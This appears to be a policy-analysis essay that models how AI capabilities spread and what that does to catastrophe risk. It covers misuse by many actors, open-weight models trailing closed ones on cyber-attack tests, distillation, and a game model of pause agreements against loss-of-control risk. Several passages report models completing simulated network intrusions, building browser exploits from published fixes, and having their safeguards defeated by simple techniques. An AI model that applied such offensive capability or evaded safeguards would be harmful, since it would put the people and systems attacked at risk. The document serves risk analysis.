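A larger group can be more dangerous even if everyone in it means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider N people who can each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants to act only if doing so benefits the world, but judges the benefit with some random error. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability p of misjudging it as beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In their example, the harm is as large as a typical error of judgement, which makes p about 16%. The chance that someone acts is then about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

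They illustrate the pattern with the hydrogen bomb. Only four governments are thought to have known its mechanism in the late 1970s, and all had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked it out and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. AI developers that could each publish a model's weights are in a similar position, because the most optimistic one decides for everybody and nobody can reverse the decision.

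Unlike the per-actor formula, this one has no time term. Each person who learns the secret decides once whether to act, and those who decide against it pose no further risk. Suppose each of the 2,560 holders in the worked example adds a one-time risk of 0.0072% instead of a yearly hazard. The four-year total is again 16.8%, and a six-month delay again reduces it to 8.8%. But by the tenth year all 2,560 have decided with or without the delay, so the delay no longer lowers the total risk. A cap on the number of holders would still lower it.

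Coordination would also reduce the risk of one actor causing harm alone, and it is less burdensome than a restriction. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people who could each act alone hold a vote, defer to an existing institution, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting. They also concede that history doesn't clearly support such deference. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its reply largely on this concession. But the objection is weaker for irreversible releases of dangerous capabilities than for political dissent, since one bad outcome could outweigh many good ones.

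### When the actors are not alike

The per-actor formula treats all holders as identical and independent. Real holders differ in skill, goals and when they get the capability, and they react to one another.

N should count only actors who can turn access into harm, because people who download the same model can differ widely in what they are able to do with it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) separates users who can only write prompts from those who can run a model on their own machines, and both from those who can build it into automated systems or alter its weights.

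Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps, with many weak actors and a few powerful ones. They found that a successful attack would probably come from a powerful actor, because weak actors seldom complete every step. If a powerful actor has a 90% chance of completing each step and a weak one has a 10% chance, one powerful actor is as dangerous as 531,441 weak ones when the chain has six steps, but only 81 when it has two. A tool that removes steps can therefore shift most of the danger from a few powerful actors to many weak ones, so that the risk grows with each new actor instead of arriving mostly with the first capable one.

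Sotos points out that, for a given average chance of acting, survival is less likely when the chances are unequal. If a million holders each have a one-in-a-million chance of acting in a given year, the chance of surviving that year is 37%. If one of them is certain to act and the rest never will, the average is the same but the chance of survival is zero.

**Order of arrival.** The most capable actors usually come first, and they may bring a large part of the risk with them. A mixed model can give them a first-arrival risk q and everyone who follows a per-actor hazard:

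P = 1 − (1 − q)·exp(−p∫N dt)

With q at 10% and the growth curve from the worked example, the four-year risk is 25.1%. A six-month delay that affects only the later actors reduces it to 17.9%. The delay removes 29% of the risk instead of 48% because it does not affect the first arrival.

Holders' choices may be correlated because many of them face the same circumstances, such as a war, or use the same method of attack. Keep the average p at 0.0001, but suppose there is a 90% chance that the method works for nobody and a 10% chance that every holder's hazard is 0.001. The four-year risk is then 8.4%, half of what it was with independent actors, and a six-month delay reduces it by less than a third, to 6.0%. In a more extreme case, each holder's hazard has a 1% chance of being 0.01 for all holders together and is otherwise zero. The risk is then 1.0% with or without the delay, because if the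 method works, there are enough actor-years to make a successful attack almost certain even after the delay. Strong correlation therefore makes per-actor risk behave much like first-arrival risk.

Actors can also influence one another. Bostrom expects the first attack of a new kind to give other people the idea, which would raise p for everyone afterwards. The first attack could just as well lower p by prompting defenders to act.

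Far more people have access to dangerous tools than wish to commit mass murder. In the worked example, p = 0.0001 could mean that one holder in a thousand wants to cause a catastrophe and has a 10% chance of succeeding each year. If only one in a million wanted to, and each of them succeeded about once a year, the four-year risk would be about 0.2%.

The type of help AI gives matters as much as the number of people who want it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* asks whether a typical American mass shooter, who has no particular expertise, would use a biological weapon instead of a gun if he could. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that AI doesn't yet change such a person's choice much, because the planning help that makes biological attacks easier also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier.

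These reasons justify a low p, but not one as low as the rate for the general population. People who seek out a dangerous capability aren't a random sample of the public, and the unilateralist's curse doesn't require bad intent. Rare bad intent also makes the two structures more similar. If almost all holders are harmless and the exception acts quickly, the harm depends on when the first dangerous person gets access, and each additional holder makes it more likely that this happens before the end date.

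### Cyberattacks

Ordinary cybercrime fits the per-actor structure best. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the yearly attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success to give an expected yearly loss. Because the harm recurs, a half-year delay still avoids half a year of attacks even after the number of attackers has levelled off.

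The AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine models, but none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the models. AI raised the number of criminals attacking small firms with ransomware but hardly changed the number attacking large firms. Restricting a better AI system can therefore keep newcomers out and also limit how often existing attackers succeed and how much damage they do. A formula in which only N changes would leave out the effect on existing attackers.

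These results are tentative. Most of the estimates came from language models simulating experts. In the one model where nine human experts also took part, the language models' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

A severe attack through one widely shared flaw is closer to first-arrival risk, so a model for cybersecurity may need both structures.

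### Engineered pathogens

For pathogens, the dispute is about whether weak actors add to the danger at all. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step in Sandberg and Nelson's chain is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than those before it. A new pathogen can cause a global catastrophe only if it spreads well among people, and nobody can calculate this from its design because spread depends mostly on the environment. Finding out requires long and expensive testing, which neither better biotechnology nor AI would make much easier. Only a well-funded group that set out to do harm could carry out this testing. He concludes that governments should use intelligence work to find such large programmes and worry less about controlling access for thousands of small actors.

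If Montague is right, N for this kind of catastrophe is very small and doesn't grow much when a model becomes public. Sandberg and Nelson's results partly support his reasoning, since they found that the hardest step is what mainly limits actors. But Montague argues for the size of the gap without measuring it, and his conclusion covers only new agents that spread around the world. He thinks a return of smallpox could probably be contained because vaccines and knowledge already exist, though containment would depend on governments acting quickly.

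The risk from smaller attacks may instead grow with each actor. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) assumes about one biological attack a year, with each tenfold increase in deaths making an attack about a third as likely. Extending that pattern gives a 0.0014% chance that any given attack kills more than five billion people. Under this assumption, doubling the number of attacks doubles the risk at every level of severity, as in the per-actor model. However, the pattern comes from much smaller events, and if Montague is right, it stops holding well below billions of deaths.

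Defences also work better against some attackers than others. A commenter on *Countermeasures & substitution effects in biosecurity* accepts that a determined attacker may study a country's defences and design around them, but says many one-off attackers would not. If so, time spent on defences would reduce the risk that grows with each new actor more than the risk from the first capable one. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who think the lone terrorist with a virus already gets too much attention, and states and organised groups dangerously little.

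### Use by states

Neither formula describes states well, because states are few and watch each other closely. The United States used nuclear weapons in war when it was the only country that had them. No state has used one in war since, even though nine now have them and a constant hazard per holder would mean that the danger grew with their number. This single history isn't conclusive. Bostrom notes that some scholars credit luck for the absence of a nuclear war.

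Bostrom has a separate category for cases in which a few powerful actors have incentives to cause great destruction. In these cases, the danger depends more on those incentives than on the number of actors. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack, which made striking first less attractive. If technology had made submarines easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the same two countries would have been far more dangerous to each other.

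Delaying a rival's access could therefore reduce the risk by keeping a weapon from a reckless government, or increase it by leaving one state with a temporary advantage and a reason to use the weapon before that advantage disappears. A model of state use has to let p depend on who else holds the capability, and the effect of delay on risk may change sign when the second state gets it.

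## How fast do capabilities spread beyond the first developers?

The worked example of per-actor risk assumed that ten actors had the capability at first and that their number doubled every six months. Actual growth depends on how quickly the capability gets cheaper to reproduce, how many actors want it at the lower price, and whether anyone publishes a downloadable version. In cybersecurity, publication mattered most for small actors in 2026, because open-weight models followed the best closed ones within months.

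### Falling costs

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how costs fall with a short chain of functions. A developer spends i dollars on computing. Hardware converts the money into b = f_h(i) operations, and training algorithms convert the operations into performance p = f_a(b), so:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something a test measures directly, such as how well a model predicts the next word. Better chips and better algorithms have two effects over time. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can afford it. The *performance effect* is that developers can get more performance from a given budget, so the largest investors reach new levels first and stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

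Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported the same performance for a tenth of the price. At these rates, the cost halved every six or seven months. Chips doubled their computing power per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these underlying trends halve the cost every six and a half months.

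If the first developer spends $100 million on training and costs fall at that pace, a group with $10 million has to wait about 22 months to train an equivalent model, and a group with $1 million about 43 months. If ten times as many actors can afford the training after each tenfold fall in cost, their number doubles every six and a half months, close to the pace in the worked example. If each tenfold fall only triples the number of actors, doubling takes almost 14 months. An analyst can therefore estimate the growth of N(t) from a cost trend and a guess about how many actors have budgets of each size.

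The guess is the weaker input, but the cost trend has problems too. Most of these figures come from image recognition before 2023. Pilz and colleagues add that computing power alone doesn't produce a good model, since large training runs are difficult to engineer and need skilled researchers. They also warn that performance improves smoothly while capabilities may appear abruptly, so an analyst cannot use a falling cost curve to predict when a particular hacking skill will become affordable.

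The performance effect matters to defenders as well as competitors, because the leader's stronger models might find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues concede that this may not work in biotechnology, where attackers may have a large advantage. The leader's edge also shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so being first no longer helps much.

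A developer that publishes its weights removes the cost of training for everyone else. The group with $1 million doesn't have to wait 43 months if another company releases an equivalent model after five months.

### When demand outgrows enforcement

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, also models the demand for a capability and the burden of policing it. Each actor compares what a capability is worth to it with what acquiring it would cost. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having, including many whom the authorities want to exclude. Enforcement has to cover the gap between the number of actors who want the capability and the number the authorities tolerate. Even if policy never changes, that gap can eventually exceed what the authorities can sustain. Sytsma finds that restrictions fail only if three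 conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them.

Suppose a government tolerates ten actors having a capability and can police 200 others who want it. Demand starts at ten actors and doubles every six and a half months, so it passes the limit of 210 after about 28 months. An export control that doubles the cost of acquisition postpones that date by six and a half months, and each further delay of the same length requires doubling the cost again. If only 150 actors would ever want the capability, enforcement would never become overloaded.

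Doubling the enforcement budget delays the spread by about six months if the cost of policing rises in proportion to the number of actors, and by almost 13 months if it rises only with the square root of that number. Sytsma therefore recommends investing in enforcement whose costs grow slowly. Tools such as export controls and rules for cloud computing mainly change the decisions of actors for whom the capability is only just worth its price. Sytsma would use the time these tools gain to build defences and to control the other inputs an attacker needs to turn a model into a weapon, because those inputs may stay scarce after the models have spread.

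The value of a cap depends heavily on when it fails. In the worked example, a cap of 160 holders kept the ten-year risk at 13.0%, compared with 82.1% without any restriction. If the cap fails after six years and all 2,560 actors then get the capability at once, the risk is 66.7%. An analyst who assumes that a cap lasts forever could therefore estimate its protection at several times its actual value.

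### How far behind are open-weight models?

In mid-2026, AISI used two kinds of cybersecurity test to measure the gap of 4 to 7 months. The first consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or exploiting a website. The easiest are for people with little security knowledge, and the eight hardest normally need an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI then looked for an earlier closed model with a similar success rate and compared the release dates.

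GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, matched a closed model released five months before it. AISI found that both pairs also matched when it used 96 tasks and let the models work much longer on each.

The second kind of test is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into without human help. AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the most capable closed models for cyber work. V4-Pro's gap on this test was therefore more than seven months.

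AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. A model that stops halfway through a range may lack a particular hacking skill or be unable to sustain a long plan. This difference affects which estimate to use. An analyst modelling criminals who want help writing a single exploit could use four months, while one modelling attacks that an AI carries out from beginning to end should start with seven.

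Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests. The gap has therefore narrowed, but two periods with a few models each are too little data to project the trend forward. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap in cybersecurity. In July 2026, it judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were closer to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which puts the overall gap at about six months. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had described GLM-5.2's ability to work as an agent as comparable to that of GPT-5.5, which is only two months older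 than GLM-5.2. Using that comparison to measure hacking ability would have halved the estimated cyber lag. CAISI's full report found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American systems.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a general index of capability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on this index since January 2026. The group's October 2025 estimate was three months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other outside data from 2025 and put the gap in general capability at four to eight months.

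| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | more than 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber capabilities | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capabilities | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Barry, index of cyber tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
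| Edwards and Emberson, general index | best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

The gap on Epoch's general index widened slightly between 2025 and 2026, while the gap AISI measured in cyber capabilities narrowed. A general index is therefore a poor substitute for a test of the dangerous capability itself, since it may show the wrong direction of change as well as the wrong number of months.

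### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

All these lags are measured backwards, from an open-weight model to the closed model it resembles. The value of delay depends on the forward lag, which is the number of months between a capability's first appearance and others having it. The two lags agree if progress is smooth, but after a sudden jump the forward lag can be longer than recent gaps suggest. AISI saw such a jump in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its results didn't predict when open-weight models would repeat it.

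Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so a little over three months later, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI found that the most reliable closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 did worse at developing exploits for flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The leading models gained full control of V8 in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

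Kimi K3's lag on this range was between three and four months if one success counts as catching up, but it had not caught up if the attack has to work most of the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need much reliability, since ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the first failed attempt. A result like this is better used in a hazard model as a probability of success than as the date on which the danger begins.

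Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer to Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would delay publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests done for Anthropic, concludes that models about as able as Mythos Preview to build complete exploits have now arrived. In its simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the result as near parity. Nathan Lambert goes further in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), saying that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold by all measures. If he is right, the lag was a little under five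 months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights in late August.

Results differ on other tests. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The leading models' CyberGym scores are within a percentage point of each other, so that test may be too close to its ceiling to show which model is ahead.

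Barry's estimate puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber tests. Counting back from August, that matches the level of January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes a test by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the firm's best result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models. It seems most likely that GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, which is what made the earlier model alarming, but not its overall cybersecurity ability.

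Others obtained a similar capability before it appeared in an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes an argument that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview, so a rival developer needed only weeks. By July, four publicly available closed models had completed The Last Ones. Their developers could still refuse requests and ban users, so the extra danger depends on how well those safeguards worked.

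Meanwhile, the leading developers' models kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. This is an example of the performance effect, since a capability comparable to Mythos Preview's became downloadable in August, but by December closed models could do considerably more.

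The same lag in months can also mean a growing difference in ability. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and the April models exceeded that pace. At the old rate, the newest models could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as models six months behind could, and at the new rate, about 2.4 times as long. This difference matters in a contest between attackers and defenders who use the newest models, while the lag in months matters for an attack that needs only a fixed level of help.

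### From a release date to a working attack

A gap between release dates tells an analyst when an actor could download something, not when that actor can use it. For a given actor, the time to acquire a capability is the shortest total over all available routes:

Acquisition time = time until the route opens + preparation still needed after that

The measured lag between the leader's model and a comparable open-weight model can differ from the time a particular actor takes to get the capability. Suppose the lag is five months. A criminal group that then needs three months to make the open-weight model useful has the capability after eight months. An intelligence service that steals the original weights in the first month and needs two weeks to set them up has it within six weeks.

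Even the starting date is uncertain, because a developer has a capability before it announces the model, perhaps for months while it runs tests. If Anthropic had been able to use Mythos Preview for two months before announcing it, the lag to GLM-5.3 would have been almost seven months instead of five. A developer can also announce an open-weight model before people can download it. Measuring to GLM-5.3's announcement instead of the release of its weights would shorten the lag by two weeks, about a tenth of the total.

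**Hardware.** Downloading the weights is free, but running a large model costs money. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing. The model worked backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet sent to users. If a user visited a malicious website, the attacker could then read files on the user's computer. The cost of hardware adds almost nothing to the lag for this attack, but searching thousands of programs for unknown flaws may require a much larger budget.

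How soon attackers can use a new model depends on their skill, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Lambert notes that in the Firefox attack, the hacker still has to set up a malicious website and wait for someone to visit it. AISI's cyber ranges leave out a different step, getting into the network, because the model starts with access. An experienced criminal group may already have a way in, which would make a new model useful to it almost immediately. An amateur may need more time to learn the missing steps than it takes for the model's weights to become available.

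**Integration.** A model needs software that lets it run commands, use tools and recover from mistakes. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that open-weight models have kept pace better on well-known tests than in varied, practical work as agents. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that on a set of programming tasks in late 2024, the best such software raised the success rate by almost 40% compared with the best model in a minimal set-up. A group that has built tools around one open-weight model can reuse some of them with a newer one, so its preparation time should fall after the first attempt. Better tools can also make an old model more dangerous long after its release, which a lag based on release dates cannot capture.

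Public evidence of harm took longer to appear than the weights did. More than a month after their release, Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed. After researchers disclosed a series of serious flaws in popular software in October 2026, he became less confident but largely stood by his view. Disclosed flaws aren't attacks, and defenders use the same models to look for them. Still, the delay suggests that a hazard model should have h rise gradually after a release rather than jump to its full value on the first day.

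The lag in cybersecurity is a poor guide to how long an attacker would take to build a biological weapon, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. In the institute's biology research, novices who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with novices who used only the internet. Someone would still have to obtain materials and carry out the protocol in a laboratory. If that takes two years, a six-month delay in access to the model postpones the weapon by the full six months only if the attacker cannot begin the laboratory work before getting access.

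**Theft before release** can eliminate the lag. Suppose a rival state has a 30% chance of stealing a model as soon as it exists, and otherwise waits six months for an open equivalent. Its average lag is 4.2 months, but if the danger comes from the first hostile actor, there is a 30% chance that withholding the model gives defenders no time. A model of delay should therefore include both outcomes and their probabilities, because the average hides the case in which the policy fails completely.

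## How do followers close the gap, and how much of a lead is left?

The lags that AISI measured are *raw leads*. A raw lead is the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. The *catch-up time* is how long a government's developers could stop work before a rival drew level. It can be much longer than the raw lead if the rival has been relying on the leader's work. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models the relation between the two and uses it to estimate how far a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

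The leader and the follower in this model are countries, with the United States and China as the example. The danger is a catastrophic failure or loss of control caused by either country's AI systems, rather than misuse by criminals.

### Why catching up takes longer than the raw lead

The follower improves in two ways. Its own research adds an amount of capability *a* each month. It also learns from the leader, for example by copying its models or using its algorithms, and this *diffusion* closes a share δ of the remaining gap G each month. If the leader halts, the gap changes at the rate:

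dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Let G₀ be the gap at the moment of the halt, and let u = δG₀/a be the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at that moment. The gap after t months is then:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)·e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(−δt) = 1/(1 + u). The catch-up time is therefore:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ

The raw lead comes from the period before the halt. If the follower was keeping pace, both countries were advancing by a + δG₀ a month, so the leader had been at the follower's level G₀/(a + δG₀) months earlier. Dividing the catch-up time by this raw lead gives:

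T*/raw lead = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u

The ratio is 1 if the follower learns nothing from the leader, and it rises as diffusion becomes more important. A follower that kept its original speed would close the gap in a time equal to the raw lead. But once the leader stops, a follower that learns from it slows down as it catches up, because there is less left to learn.

Suppose the raw lead is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12 months. This ratio of 2 requires u to be about 3.9, so diffusion accounts for u/(1 + u), or roughly 80%, of the follower's progress when the leader halts. The table shows this case with a starting gap of 100 units.

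| Months after the halt | Gap remaining | Follower's monthly progress | Part due to diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The halt also doubles the time the follower takes to reach the leader's present level, from 6 months to 12. The 6-month figure assumes that the leader carries on and the gap stays at 100 units. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, uses this delay to argue for slowing American AI development even without an agreement, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal.

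A leader can also slow down without halting. If it advances at a steady pace v, the gap moves towards (v − a)/δ. In the example, a leader that halves its speed ends up 37 units ahead, with a catch-up time of 6.8 months. If the leader moves slower than the follower's own research pace a, which is about a fifth of the leader's original speed, the follower eventually overtakes it unless the leader finishes first. In the full version of the model, the leader can stay ahead by spending as little as 0.85% of its computing power on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. But at that minimum the follower catches up just as the leader finishes, so the leader has almost no time to respond to a setback.

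### How much do followers depend on the leader?

The 80% figure is based on two judgements by the AI Futures Project, that the American raw lead over China was about 4 to 8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan infers the amount of diffusion from these judgements. With a catch-up time of 12 months, a raw lead of 4 months implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and a raw lead of 8 months implies 58%. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress and closes 10.6% of the gap each month, though nobody has measured either figure.

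*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) gives some reason to doubt them. It compares each developer's new model with the developer's previous model and with the best rival models. Developers improved more in areas where they were behind, but a stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model. The estimated effect of the rival's level was −0.078, with a standard error of 0.116. If three months pass between models, Gan's diffusion rate would imply an effect of about +0.27. The comparison removes any improvement common to all developers in a given quarter, so it would miss advances that reached every developer at once. Still, developers that are behind may catch up partly because early improvements are easier to make. If that were the only reason, a halt by the leader wouldn't slow them, and the catch-up time would be close to 6 months.

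Distillation is the channel of diffusion with the most public evidence. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, cites Lambert's estimate that the exchanges Anthropic reported contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (small pieces of text). If the three accused companies split these evenly, each company's share would be 8 to 21 times as much text as DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1 on worked examples. One of the three, MiniMax, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A follower can also use a stronger model to clean its data or to grade its own model's attempts at tasks. Other Chinese developers can then distil from that follower's model, so one successful campaign can shorten the lag for several followers.

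None of this shows how many months distillation saves. CNAS says that measuring it directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied material, and that large training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle this either. Chinese models do best on science and programming tests, which may be because those skills are easy to distil or because their developers prioritised them. CNAS also argues that competitive companies wouldn't keep distilling if it didn't help them. But the benefit only has to exceed the expected cost, which *AI Distillation Attacks*, from another think tank, IAPS, calls trivial.

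IAPS also reports disagreement about how well distillation works. A stronger model's answers don't always improve a weaker one, and distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. CNAS thinks it does help with reinforcement learning, because the stronger model can be used to determine which attempts to reward.

Distillation also complicates the division between diffusion and the follower's own research. IAPS cites Anthropic's observation that large-scale distillation still needs a lot of computing power, so chip restrictions would reduce δ as well as *a*. But CNAS points out that American servers generate the training material, which frees the follower's own chips for research. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) adds that the copying firm saves on data and can undercut the leader's prices. If lower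 profits then led the leader to invest less, distillation would shorten the lead by slowing the leader as well as by helping the follower catch up.

In Gan's full model, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time. Completely stopping distillation would halve diffusion only if distillation made up half of it. If distillation made up a quarter, stopping it would add less than two months.

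### Why the lead shrinks during a pause

If both countries pause, the capability gap stays the same, but the time needed to close it falls because each country keeps building data centres. Computing power doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, and research speed rises with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that secretly resumes work as soon as the pause begins needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, compared with 8.6 months if it resumes after one year and 5.7 months if it resumes after two.

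The simple formula gives similar results. Doubling *a* reduces u to about 2 and the catch-up time to 8.2 months, and quadrupling it reduces the time to 5.1 months. Extra chips speed up only the follower's own research, so the catch-up time falls by less than half each year. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would start with a catch-up time of 6 months, which would fall to 3.3 after one year and 1.7 after two.

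An inspection system that is good enough at the start can therefore fail later. Suppose inspectors can discover a secret programme within ten months. At the start of the pause, this leaves the leader two months to respond. A year into the pause, the follower has already overtaken the leader by the time inspectors discover the programme.

Gan uses a game to work out how long an agreement could last. Each country receives 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances without an answer, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Inspectors discover a secret programme at a rate of m per month. If they do so before the follower has caught up, the leader restarts and the cheating country receives 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when:

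e^(−mT*) ≤ (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0)

This requires m·T* to be at least 0.383, which means a 32% chance of discovering a secret programme in time. This low chance is enough because a country that cheats risks losing a good agreement. But 68% of secret programmes would still succeed, so a government that wanted more certainty would need more inspections.

Inspections cost each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. Together, the two conditions require a catch-up time of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below this threshold 18.9 months into the pause, so the agreement can last only until then. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, pausing becomes more valuable and the agreement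 can last until month 25.5.

Gan says the values behind these payoffs are not based on evidence. The game also assumes that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself. In the same simulation, a leader that ignored a secret programme and waited out a 36-month pause would lose its lead for a time but still finish first. This is because the leader's own research is much faster and, once the follower is ahead, it has nothing to copy. The 18.9-month figure therefore applies only if a temporary lead is enough to do lasting damage, for example because a country could use it militarily.

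### From months of lead to the risk of catastrophe

The model measures capability F on a scale from 0, where AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from one to the other. The hazard rate λ at any moment is:

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard at capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. S is the accumulated knowledge from safety research, and it reduces both hazards. A year of safety research at the normal rate lowers the hazard at every later capability level by 64%. The follower's systems have the same hazards, but the follower learns about safety only half as fast.

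A full-speed race leads to catastrophe with a probability of 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and moves its research computing into safety, the probability falls to 29%. Halving diffusion as well lowers it to 18%, for two reasons. A slower follower adds less hazard of its own, which lowers the probability by 4.4 percentage points even if the pause stays at 12 months. The leader can also pause for about three months longer without losing its lead, which lowers it by another 6.9 points. The two reductions total 11.2 points because of rounding.

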